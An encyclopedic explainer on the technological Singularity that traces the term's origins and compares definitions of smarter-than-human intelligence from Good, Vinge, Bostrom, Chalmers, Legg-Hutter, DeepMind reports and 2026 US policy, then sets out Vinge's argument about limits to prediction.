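# The Singularity: what the term means and the proposed routes to smarter-than-human intelligence

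## Where the word comes from and the meanings it has acquired

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical turning point in history caused by technology. Writers on the subject agree on little beyond that. Some mean the arrival of minds smarter than any human. Others mean a runaway process in which such minds design still smarter ones, a date beyond which nobody alive today can foresee events, or a period in which technology and the economy grow faster than ever before. People can and do accept one of these ideas while rejecting the rest. The word is borrowed from mathematics and physics, and some of the confusion about its meaning comes from that origin.

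### The mathematical and the physical sense

In mathematics, the simplest kind of singularity is a point where a function has no finite value. For example, 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. At zero the formula gives no value, though zero itself is an ordinary number.

The same thing happens in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When enough matter collapses under its own weight, the equations give a black hole with a singularity at its centre, where density becomes infinite. Physicists usually take this to mean that the theory stops applying there. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) says that the infinities in both Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity show where each theory stops applying, and are not a reason to discard it.

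A black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary around its centre that not even light can escape from, so an outside observer cannot see what happens inside. Writers about the future can therefore use the black hole as an image of a quantity that shoots up until the equations fail, or of a boundary that nobody can see across. The second image does not imply any particular speed of change.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the second picture in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". (Strictly, the black hole's horizon hides its centre.) The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the passage in its *Singularity* entry. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge describes the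 piece as his first published writing on the Singularity. The word had appeared in print in a similar sense a quarter of a century earlier.

### Ulam's report of a conversation

Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. In one sentence, he recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. He writes that these changes make humanity appear to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not continue in its familiar form.

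People have since read more into that sentence than it contains. It doesn't mention thinking machines or machines that improve themselves, although von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata, which Ulam describes a few pages later. It includes no date or equation, and "gives the appearance of approaching" is weaker than a forecast. Just before it, von Neumann worries that civilisation may stop valuing abstract science because the interests of humanity may change, so the context isn't computing either.

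It is also unclear whether the wording is von Neumann's or Ulam's. Ulam puts quotation marks around von Neumann's remark about the interests of humanity but not around the sentence on the singularity, which is his own summary of a conversation. Later writers often drop this distinction. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), for instance, attributes the sentence directly to von Neumann and adds an "alleged definition" about progress becoming incomprehensibly rapid, which does not appear in the obituary passage. The sentence on the singularity already appears word for word in the draft Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, with an apology for having written it in haste (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958).

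"Essential singularity" is also a technical term for the wildest kind of singularity. Arbitrarily close to one, a function comes as near as you like to every possible value, so you can't tell where it is heading by watching it approach. Ulam does not say whether either man meant the term that strictly. On the next page he describes von Neumann's forecasts of political events as "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is first known. Singularities obstruct this technique. Ulam does not link the two passages, though they could be combined into a theory of why the future becomes unforeseeable. He records that von Neumann was amazingly good at forecasting the approach of the Second World War, but afterwards expected an almost immediate calamity that never came.

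### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The phrase "ever accelerating" leaves open how fast the acceleration is, which determines whether there is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Suppose two quantities both start at 1. Quantity A doubles every year. Quantity B takes a year to double the first time, half a year the second time, a quarter of a year the third time, and so on.

| Size | When A gets there | When B gets there |
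|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 8 | 3 years | 1.75 years |
| 16 | 4 years | 1.875 years |
| 1,024 | 10 years | about 17 hours short of 2 years |
| 1,048,576 | 20 years | about 1 minute short of 2 years |

A grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. It becomes enormous, but its size is finite on every date. B grows hyperbolically. Its doubling times in years, 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never add up to more than 2, so B must double infinitely many times before the end of the second year. A smooth curve through its points is 2/(2 − t), with t in years, which is undefined at t = 2 just as 1/x is undefined at x = 0. The date at which a growth formula reaches infinity is called a finite-time singularity.

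Both curves come out of one equation that Sandberg takes from the economics of growth:

growth of X per unit of time = g × X^φ

Here g is a constant and the exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly the size of X feeds back into its own growth. Growth is exponential when φ is 1, and X reaches infinity in finite time when φ is above 1. Quantity B is the case φ = 2, g = ½. If g stays at ½ and X again starts from 1, X reaches infinity in 20 years with φ = 1.1 and in 200 years with φ = 1.01. This is why Sandberg finds that models with even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

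Multiplying the exponential's growth rate by 1 + log X gives a double exponential, which grows faster than A but is finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm in that factor makes the curve reach infinity at a finite date. So a chart that bends upward more steeply than an exponential does not by itself show that a finite-time singularity is coming.

No population or economy becomes infinite. Several researchers claimed that a hyperbola fitted world population well, but the population has not followed that curve since 1970. Some critics conclude that a technological singularity is physically impossible and that we can ignore the idea. Sandberg thinks this is a mistake, because a model can describe the present well and still break down later, and the infinity then indicates that some other process will take over before the predicted date. His argument seems right, but it also limits what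 believers can infer from the equation, since a formula that must fail before a given date cannot describe the world on that date.

### The Singularity Institute's definition

The definition that matters most for how the Singularity might be reached comes from the Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and that has since renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Sandberg quotes it from the institute's website: the Singularity is "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". This definition does not mention a growth curve.

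This definition does not specify a technology. Genetic engineering would satisfy it by producing a handful of people well beyond any human intellect on record, even if computers stayed as they were. An economy that doubled every month through ordinary human ingenuity and a great many robots would not satisfy it, but might well satisfy the broader definition in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012), which describes the Singularity as an event or phase that radically changes civilisation.

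The same sentence opens *What is the Singularity?* (2010), an unsigned text that appears to be a repost of the institute's own overview page. It names these technologies:

- artificial intelligence, which it describes as the one people mention most
- direct brain-computer interfaces
- biological augmentation of the brain
- genetic engineering
- very high-resolution scans of the brain, followed by emulation on a computer

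Genetic engineering is one way of augmenting a brain biologically, so the list comes down to four routes. Any one of them would be enough, and a single mind significantly smarter than a human would count. The text also calls the technologies independent, and having several independent routes makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. But these are only partly independent, because emulation needs powerful computers, as AI does, and both emulation and implants need a good understanding of the brain.

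MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* lists the same routes but gives the three other than AI more of a supporting role. An emulated brain would at first be faster than a human brain but not smarter, and enhancing human brains would be useful partly because the enhanced people could solve the hard problems of AI sooner.

The institute did not always keep to its own definition. *What is the Singularity?* goes on to describe a feedback loop in which smarter minds build still smarter ones, and minds that think a million times faster than ours. It then says "the basic definition" points out that human powers of extrapolation fail at this point, but that is a further claim that needs its own argument. According to the think tank IEET, the organisers of the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, defined the Singularity in 2009 as an "event horizon" in predictability that *follows*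 the creation of strong AI or the enhancement of human intelligence. This definition treats as a cause what the institute had earlier called the Singularity itself.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) tried to stop this sort of slippage by separating three schools of thought and giving each a core claim and a stronger one.

Accelerating Change is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It holds that technological change speeds up further technological change, so people are wrong to expect the future to bring only about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that the curves of technological progress are smooth enough to predict when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive.

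Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, starts from the observation that human brains have produced all progress so far. Once technology improves on those brains, the future becomes different in kind. In the strong version, it becomes absolutely unpredictable, since predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being as smart as that mind. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, arguing that anyone who could predict its moves could play chess at its level.

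He associates the third school, the Intelligence Explosion, with the statistician I. J. Good and himself. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and minds reach superintelligence before physical limits stop them.

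Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. A school, he says, needs premises that lead to a conclusion, not just a definition. The old *Extropian FAQ*, a document of an early futurist movement, defined the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. He rejects this definition because it gives no reason to care about that moment in particular.

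Yudkowsky, who devised the scheme, is a party to the dispute, and the scheme classifies claims better than it classifies people. Danaylov places Vinge in the Intelligence Explosion school as much as in the Event Horizon school, and Sandberg agrees that Vinge's main essay on the subject uses several meanings at once. The institute's definition is not a separate school in this scheme but a premise that the second and third schools share and the first does not need. Despite his scheme, Yudkowsky advises readers on his website to forget the word, complaining that it has picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations" since the institute's early days.

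### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg's survey, reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* in 2013, is broader. He collects whatever meanings the term has had in the literature, whether or not an argument accompanies them.

| Meaning | What it claims | Who holds it, per Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, John Smart |
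| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of the next | Gary Flake |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence | Singularity Institute |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vinge |
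| F. Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation, for example when AIs succeed humanity | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Sornette, West |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the Singularity is where it starts to slow | *Extropian FAQ*, Modis |
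| I. Infinite progress | Some rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time | Few, if any |

Sandberg sees the same three large groupings in this list as Yudkowsky does, and treats the emergence of superintelligence as the outcome of the intelligence explosion. But the individual meanings differ. Under meaning H, which Yudkowsky discarded, the Singularity could be in the past. In one model of progress in physics, for example, the midpoint of the S-curve is in 1925. Meaning I is the only one that takes the mathematical infinity literally, and it has almost no supporters.

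Meaning D can come true without any acceleration. Sandberg sketches a case in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low start. For a long time little seems to happen, because people are bad at distinguishing levels of ability far below their own. Then machine intelligence passes through the narrow range of human ability and exceeds it. Observers would report a sudden leap, even though the machines had improved by the same amount every year.

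## What counts as smarter than human

The Singularity Institute's definition depends on the phrase "smarter than human", which it doesn't explain. Outperforming people at one task isn't enough, since a pocket calculator beats everybody at arithmetic and nobody calls it smarter than a person. Writers disagree about whether to compare the new mind with the cleverest individual or a whole research field, and about whether speed alone counts as superiority. The same system can therefore qualify under one standard but not another.

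### Cleverer than the cleverest person

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition people still use. Because it covers all intellectual activities, a machine that outclassed every mathematician but negotiated worse than an average diplomat would not qualify. Designing machines is one of these activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion.

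In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divides machine intelligence into three stages. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument for runaway growth in intelligence moves from each stage to the next. The mouse comparison conveys a very large gap but provides no unit for measuring it, and no test gives comparable scores to mice and humans, so AI++ is easier to imagine than to verify. The gap between AI and AI+ is also wide, since a system as capable as a good engineer would be well above the human average but still not AI+.

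### Faster minds and better minds

Neither definition settles whether speed alone could make a mind smarter than human. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) calls a very fast human-equivalent mind only "weak superhumanity" and says that strong superhumanity would take more than a higher clock speed. He imagines a dog's mind running at enormous speed and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight.

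Still, a sped-up human mind would be formidable. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than normal would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds and a thousand years of thinking in less than nine hours.

Bostrom (2014) shows in *Superintelligence* why people take such factors seriously. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times as many. But this ratio compares components and doesn't measure how fast a whole mind would run, because a computer may need a huge number of cycles to reproduce one event in one neuron.

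The rest of the world would not speed up either. To a mind a million times faster than ours, a one-hour experiment would seem to last 114 years. Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments:

| Speed of thought | Thinking takes | Waiting takes | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9 years | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1,000 times faster | about 3 days | 1 year | 1 year and 3 days |
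| 1,000,000 times faster | about 5 minutes | 1 year | 1 year and 5 minutes |

The project gets about ten times faster in both cases, and the second thousandfold gain saves three days. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists this among the limits on any superintelligence, because nobody can speed up an experiment on organisms, economies or the weather unless a simulation is precise enough to replace it. Speed would matter far more in mathematics and much of programming, which involve little waiting.

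### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom calls a mind superintelligent if it thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". He describes three forms superintelligence could take.

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system.
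- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind.

Companies and scientific communities are already collective intelligences, but Bostrom thinks any of them would need very great enhancement to become superintelligent. Software could make that enhancement easier. Training a human expert takes decades, and the expert can't be duplicated. But Genewein and colleagues point out that operators can copy an AI system with everything it has learned, and that identical copies can share what they learn afterwards.

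Quality is the hardest of the three to define. Bostrom says a quality superintelligence would surpass us at least as clearly as we surpass chimpanzees or elephants, and slow thinking is not the only reason those animals can't do science. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch denies that any such further step exists. He argues that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood, and that such minds differ only in speed and memory, both of which technology can supply. If he is right, a quality superintelligence would just be a speed superintelligence with more memory.

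Some evidence suggests that more time cannot fully make up for lower-quality thinking. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in virtually every serious domain, including chess, however much computing power people add. Breakthroughs have come from better ways of choosing what to search. Deutsch could answer that a fast enough human would discover those better ways too. Bostrom does not need to win this dispute, because he thinks a superintelligence of any one form could eventually build the others.

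### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence without mentioning humans at all. Informally, they take it to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is any set of rules that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. It is computable if a computer program could run it. The formula is:

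Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent π. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

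In a simplified example with only three environments, complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits give weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that performs perfectly in the most complex environment and earns nothing in the other two scores about 0.001. A generalist that earns half the possible reward in all three scores about 0.079, roughly 80 times as much. The measure therefore favors agents that perform well across many environments, especially simple ones.

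AIXI, a mathematical agent defined by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the one it is in, and initially gives simpler hypotheses higher probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the action with the best expected long-run reward, averaged over the remaining hypotheses. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because it will try something unfamiliar whenever the information is likely to increase its later reward.

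Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. This makes both AIXI and the measure uncomputable, and real systems can only approximate them from below. AIXI is also the best only on average. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, accept that a more specialised learning method may beat it on a particular set of benchmarks. They also concede that AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world it is reasoning about, since it is uncomputable and considers only computable worlds, although later work has extended the theory to deal with this.

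The weights raise a deeper problem because they depend on the length of the shortest program, which varies with the programming language, or strictly with the choice of universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). Legg and Hutter's theory doesn't single out one such machine. Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky choice can make AIXI behave very badly. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective, a serious concession from one of the measure's inventors. Any ranking of two agents by the formula therefore depends on a choice about which worlds count as simple.

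The formula doesn't measure speed either. Agent and environment take turns, so an agent that replies in a microsecond gets the same score as one that gives the same reply after a week. Nobody can compute a person's score, so the formula doesn't mark the point where "smarter than human" begins. Genewein and colleagues use it to support the idea of a continuum of general intelligence with a theoretical maximum, rather than applying it literally, and they describe the regions they care about in human terms.

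### Levels measured against people

Meredith Ringel Morris, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), also mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed a five-level scale in *Levels of AGI*. They placed software with no AI, such as a calculator, below the first level.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
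| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

"Levels of AGI" rates narrow and general systems separately. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, gets level 5 as a narrow system. A general system at level 5 would be artificial superintelligence (ASI). The levels are based on percentiles of people who have the skill in question, so a level 2 translator has to match the median translator, not the median person. Level 5 is the top level and covers any system that outperforms all humans, so the scale doesn't measure how far beyond the best human a system has gone.

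Genewein and colleagues extend this comparison from individuals to groups. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and must do so on virtually every kind of task that interests people. It should also take no more than a tenth of the time.

The threshold limits people to 2010 technology because human ability grows with human tools, so a threshold that allowed any technology would keep moving. In the extreme case, the experts could build an ASI first and have it solve the problem, and no machine could ever beat them. But fixing the date means that nobody can run the contest. Judges would have to guess what the 2010 team would have achieved, which is easier for a problem that researchers were already working on than for a new one.

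The report explains that the bar is set so high partly to avoid arguing about whether millions of copies of an AI are one system or many. Another good reason is that some organisations already outperform every individual. No single person could design a modern airliner, for example. A machine that outperformed each individual engineer but not an aircraft manufacturer would be astonishing, yet it still couldn't do things that human civilisation can't.

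Even a system that cleared this bar could not send signals faster than light or solve the halting problem (deciding, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop). Genewein and colleagues add that these limits don't settle the questions people usually ask, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

### Definitions in politics and law

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The wording is close to Bostrom's. However, "all humans" could mean each human or all of them working together, and DeepMind's experts would satisfy only the second reading. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is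 strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes that demand.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a bill they unveiled in September 2026, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to reach that level. Most writers call AI that matches humans AGI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the ban as covering AI that "exceeds" human cognition, which is a higher threshold. Sanders and Casar also include any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

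The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. These abilities are signs of danger more than of general intelligence, since a narrow program could help design pathogens and do nothing else.

The US government uses a much looser definition. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Under section 3 of the order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term means whatever "artificial intelligence" already meant in federal law, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*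 gives that meaning as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a proper definition for Congress. No such definition appears to have become law by the start of December. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What’s In A Name?* (2026), notes that only Congress can change the statute and that the order doesn't specify whether the draft will be public. Trump said on 28 November that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would make the term mandatory, but IBTimes UK, in *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*, found that the commission had announced no formal change. Making the term mandatory would still not define the level of intelligence it refers to.

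### The definitions applied to four cases

The people who wrote the definitions made only a few of the judgments below. The rest apply the wording of the definitions to cases those people did not discuss.

| Definition | AlphaFold | Strongest general AI model of late 2026 | Human mind run 1,000 times faster | Large research organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | No | No | Only as software, and if speed counts | No, not a machine |
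| Vinge's strong superhumanity | No | No | No, weak only | No |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | No | No | Yes, speed form | No |
| Chalmers's AI+ | No | Probably not | Only as software, and if speed counts | No, not artificial |
| Legg-Hutter score | Very low | Unknown | Same as at normal speed | Unknown |
| Morris's level 5, general | No, narrow only | No | Doubtful | Not covered |
| ASI in Genewein and colleagues | No | No | No | No, it resembles the yardstick |
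| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | No | Doubtful | Not covered |
| Bill by Sanders and Casar | No | Arguably yes | Arguably, as software | No |
| US executive order | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |

AlphaFold is the easy case. It is superhuman at one thing, and only the executive order counts that as enough.

The strongest general models are harder to classify because their abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues list recent feats by AI systems that include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding and drafting patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in Linux. They also describe continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as clear weaknesses of current models. These weaknesses rule the models out under definitions that use "all" or "virtually all". The Sanders and Casar bill uses only "a broad range", and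 a prosecutor could reasonably argue that today's models already match people across such a range.

The definitions disagree most about the fast human. Bostrom counts it as smarter than human, Vinge counts it only in the weak sense, and the Legg-Hutter formula doesn't distinguish it from a human at normal speed. To meet the DeepMind bar, an ASI would have to match at least 100,000 years of labour within one year, the amount ten thousand experts put in over ten years. A single mind running at a thousand times normal speed would fall far short, with only 1,000 years of labour. At a million times normal speed it would put in ten times the experts' total, although it would still have to wait for its experiments.

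### The objection that intelligence is not one quantity

Kevin Kelly (2017), a founding editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. On this view, minds are bundles of separate abilities. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people couldn't do, but there is no common scale for comparing that ability with skill at algebra. A machine could therefore keep becoming more capable without ever reaching a point where it counted as smarter than humans.

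Kelly is right about mixed cases. If a model codes better than nearly anyone but plans worse than a competent office manager, whether it is smarter than a human depends on how much weight you give each skill. Genewein and colleagues expect mixed cases to continue, since they think progress may well be jagged even if intelligence is a continuum in theory.

But the objection doesn't apply to Good's definition, or to the others that require superiority at everything. If one mind is better than another at every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, just as a decathlete who wins all ten events wins under any scoring system, so no common scale is needed. The drawback is that a machine could transform science and still not count as superintelligent because people beat it at a few things.

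Others defend a common scale on statistical grounds. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor called g. This pattern describes differences between humans, who share a brain design, and need not hold for machines. Researchers have developed ways to combine AI models' results on many benchmarks into one scale, which Genewein and colleagues consider a sound basis for extrapolation. Such a scale can track progress, but it covers only the abilities that the benchmarks test.

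Chalmers concedes more to the objection than most, but still thinks his argument survives it. The argument needs only some capacity that helps its owner create systems with more of that capacity, and that tends to bring other important abilities with it. Skill at designing AI might be such a capacity, even if there is no general quantity called intelligence. The dispute is then about whether these abilities do in fact improve together, rather than about the meaning of a word. A machine could be superb at designing its successors without those successors getting better at medicine or politics.

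## The Singularity as a limit to prediction

Vernor Vinge, a novelist and a mathematician at San Diego State University, made the best-known case that nobody can predict what will happen after superhuman minds arrive. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he dates the idea to a 1982 panel, where it struck him that human-level machine intelligence would very soon make things very different. He thought the result would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us".

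In the same interview, Vinge distinguishes his view from von Neumann's, which he takes to be that technology would become too advanced for anyone to know what comes next. Vinge holds that the Singularity has to be caused by a mind smarter than a human, so fast progress by ordinary people doesn't qualify, however bewildering it gets.

### The argument in steps

Vinge did not set out his argument as premises and a conclusion, but it comes down to this:

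1. Forecasts about technology and society assume that humans will make the important inventions and decisions.
2. Once greater minds exist, they will make most of them.
3. Humans cannot reproduce the reasons for which a much greater mind chooses one thing over another.
4. Human forecasts therefore fail from the arrival of such minds onwards.

The first step is true of most everyday forecasting. Someone who predicts car sales ten years ahead makes assumptions about people, namely that buyers will still want to travel and that engineers will find batteries about as hard to improve as they do now.

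Vinge (1993) supported the second step with a comparison to evolution in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can test a plan in their heads and drop it if it fails, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that minds able to run such tests faster still would be as far ahead of us as we are of other animals. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

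The third step rests on Vinge's analogy in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. This is a stronger claim than that inventions are hard to predict, which has always been true. Nobody in 1800 foresaw radio, but a good teacher could have explained it to an engineer of that time in a few weeks. Vinge expects that we could not understand events after the Singularity even if someone explained them to us. Deutsch, who thinks nothing is in principle beyond human understanding, would reject this step.

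### Characters smarter than their author

Vinge first noticed the problem as a writer. In the 1983 *Omni* piece, he said the Singularity already troubled a number of science-fiction authors because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He said a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible. By 1993 he was writing of "an opaque wall across the future". Authors had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond that wall.

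The magazine editor John W. Campbell had put the difficulty more bluntly when he rejected a story by Vinge about a human with superhuman intelligence. He told Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author can say that a character is a genius who has solved a problem, but the author has to think of the solution before putting it on the page.

An author can partly get around this by spending a month on a reply that the character makes in a second, and by looking up everything the character is supposed to know. This lets the author imitate a faster mind, but not one that has better ideas than the author could ever have.

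Novelists have mostly avoided portraying the greater minds directly. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the characters in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) skip over the apparent Singularity in suspended animation, and Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows characters who stay essentially human as the solar system is remade. Such books describe what greater minds did without reproducing their thoughts, and a forecaster might be able to do the same.

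### Vinge's routes, and the case for amplifying humans

In 1993 Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
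- Biologists could find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

This list omits brain emulation and includes networks, unlike the Singularity Institute's. Vinge wrote that the first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, and added in a later reprint that the fourth does too, indirectly. Vinge (2010) later listed "Digital Gaia" separately, describing a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors, and said that in this context biological life "doesn't have legs".

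Vinge thought that intelligence amplification, which makes people smarter instead of building a separate mind, was probably a much easier route than pure AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, whereas AI researchers would have to work out what a mind is before they could build one. Amplification had also already started, though nobody called it that. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting mixed teams of people and computers into chess tournaments, and developing ways to use a network away from a desk, as smartphones now allow.

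It is uncertain whether amplification would be safer. Vinge (2005) argued in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* that it might let researchers keep up with events near the edge of the runaway and so retain some control. But in 1993 he had written that he had hoped to find clearly safer approaches through amplification and had failed. One reviewer of that essay warned that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge's friend Mike Gannis added that humans carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" from evolution, while a machine designed from scratch could be much less destructive. Vinge accepted this objection as valid. In 2010 he still doubted that abrupt amplification would be especially safe, though he noted that it could also happen gradually.

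Amplification also affects the argument about prediction, because the forecasters would be getting smarter too. In an email discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see the Singularity as more of a horizon, which recedes as you approach it. He kept the term "Singularity" partly because he doubted that this person would still be the same individual in any useful sense. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child.

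### The dates and the signs

In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He gave calendar dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years.

Vinge also described a workshop in August 1992 where most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers could be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the first gap would take about 15 years to close and the second about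 50. Vinge expected many false starts with the software even after the hardware was ready. In 2010 he said he was keeping to his predicted schedule, which had not yet ended when he died in 2024.

Vinge named several signs that the Singularity was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, until only a small elite did truly productive work. Radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. He thought the delay had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. Other artists would face the same difficulty as science-fiction writers. None of this is strong evidence, since ordinary automation and better communications could produce the same signs. Vinge did not expect any clear warning of the event itself, and thought it would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it.

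The signs of failure he described in his 2007 talk are more specific. Programmers never learn to exploit the growing power of hardware, and large software projects collapse so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Demand for faster chips then falls, and manufacturers slow down despite facing no physical barrier. In 2005, he had suggested a formula for this kind of failure, in which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Hardware 1,000 times better than some starting level would then add three units of software performance, and hardware a million times better would add only six.

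Vinge called the result the Age of Failed Dreams, and for such a world he sketched scenarios that run tens of thousands of years ahead. One is a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, another is a long golden age, and the third is a repeating cycle of collapse and recovery. He found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age, but admitted that he could not say how deep or long the collapses would be. He evidently thought scenarios on this scale were worth drawing up as long as humans remained in charge, so his limit to prediction depends on the arrival of greater-than-human minds, not on distance in time.

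### What a weaker player can predict

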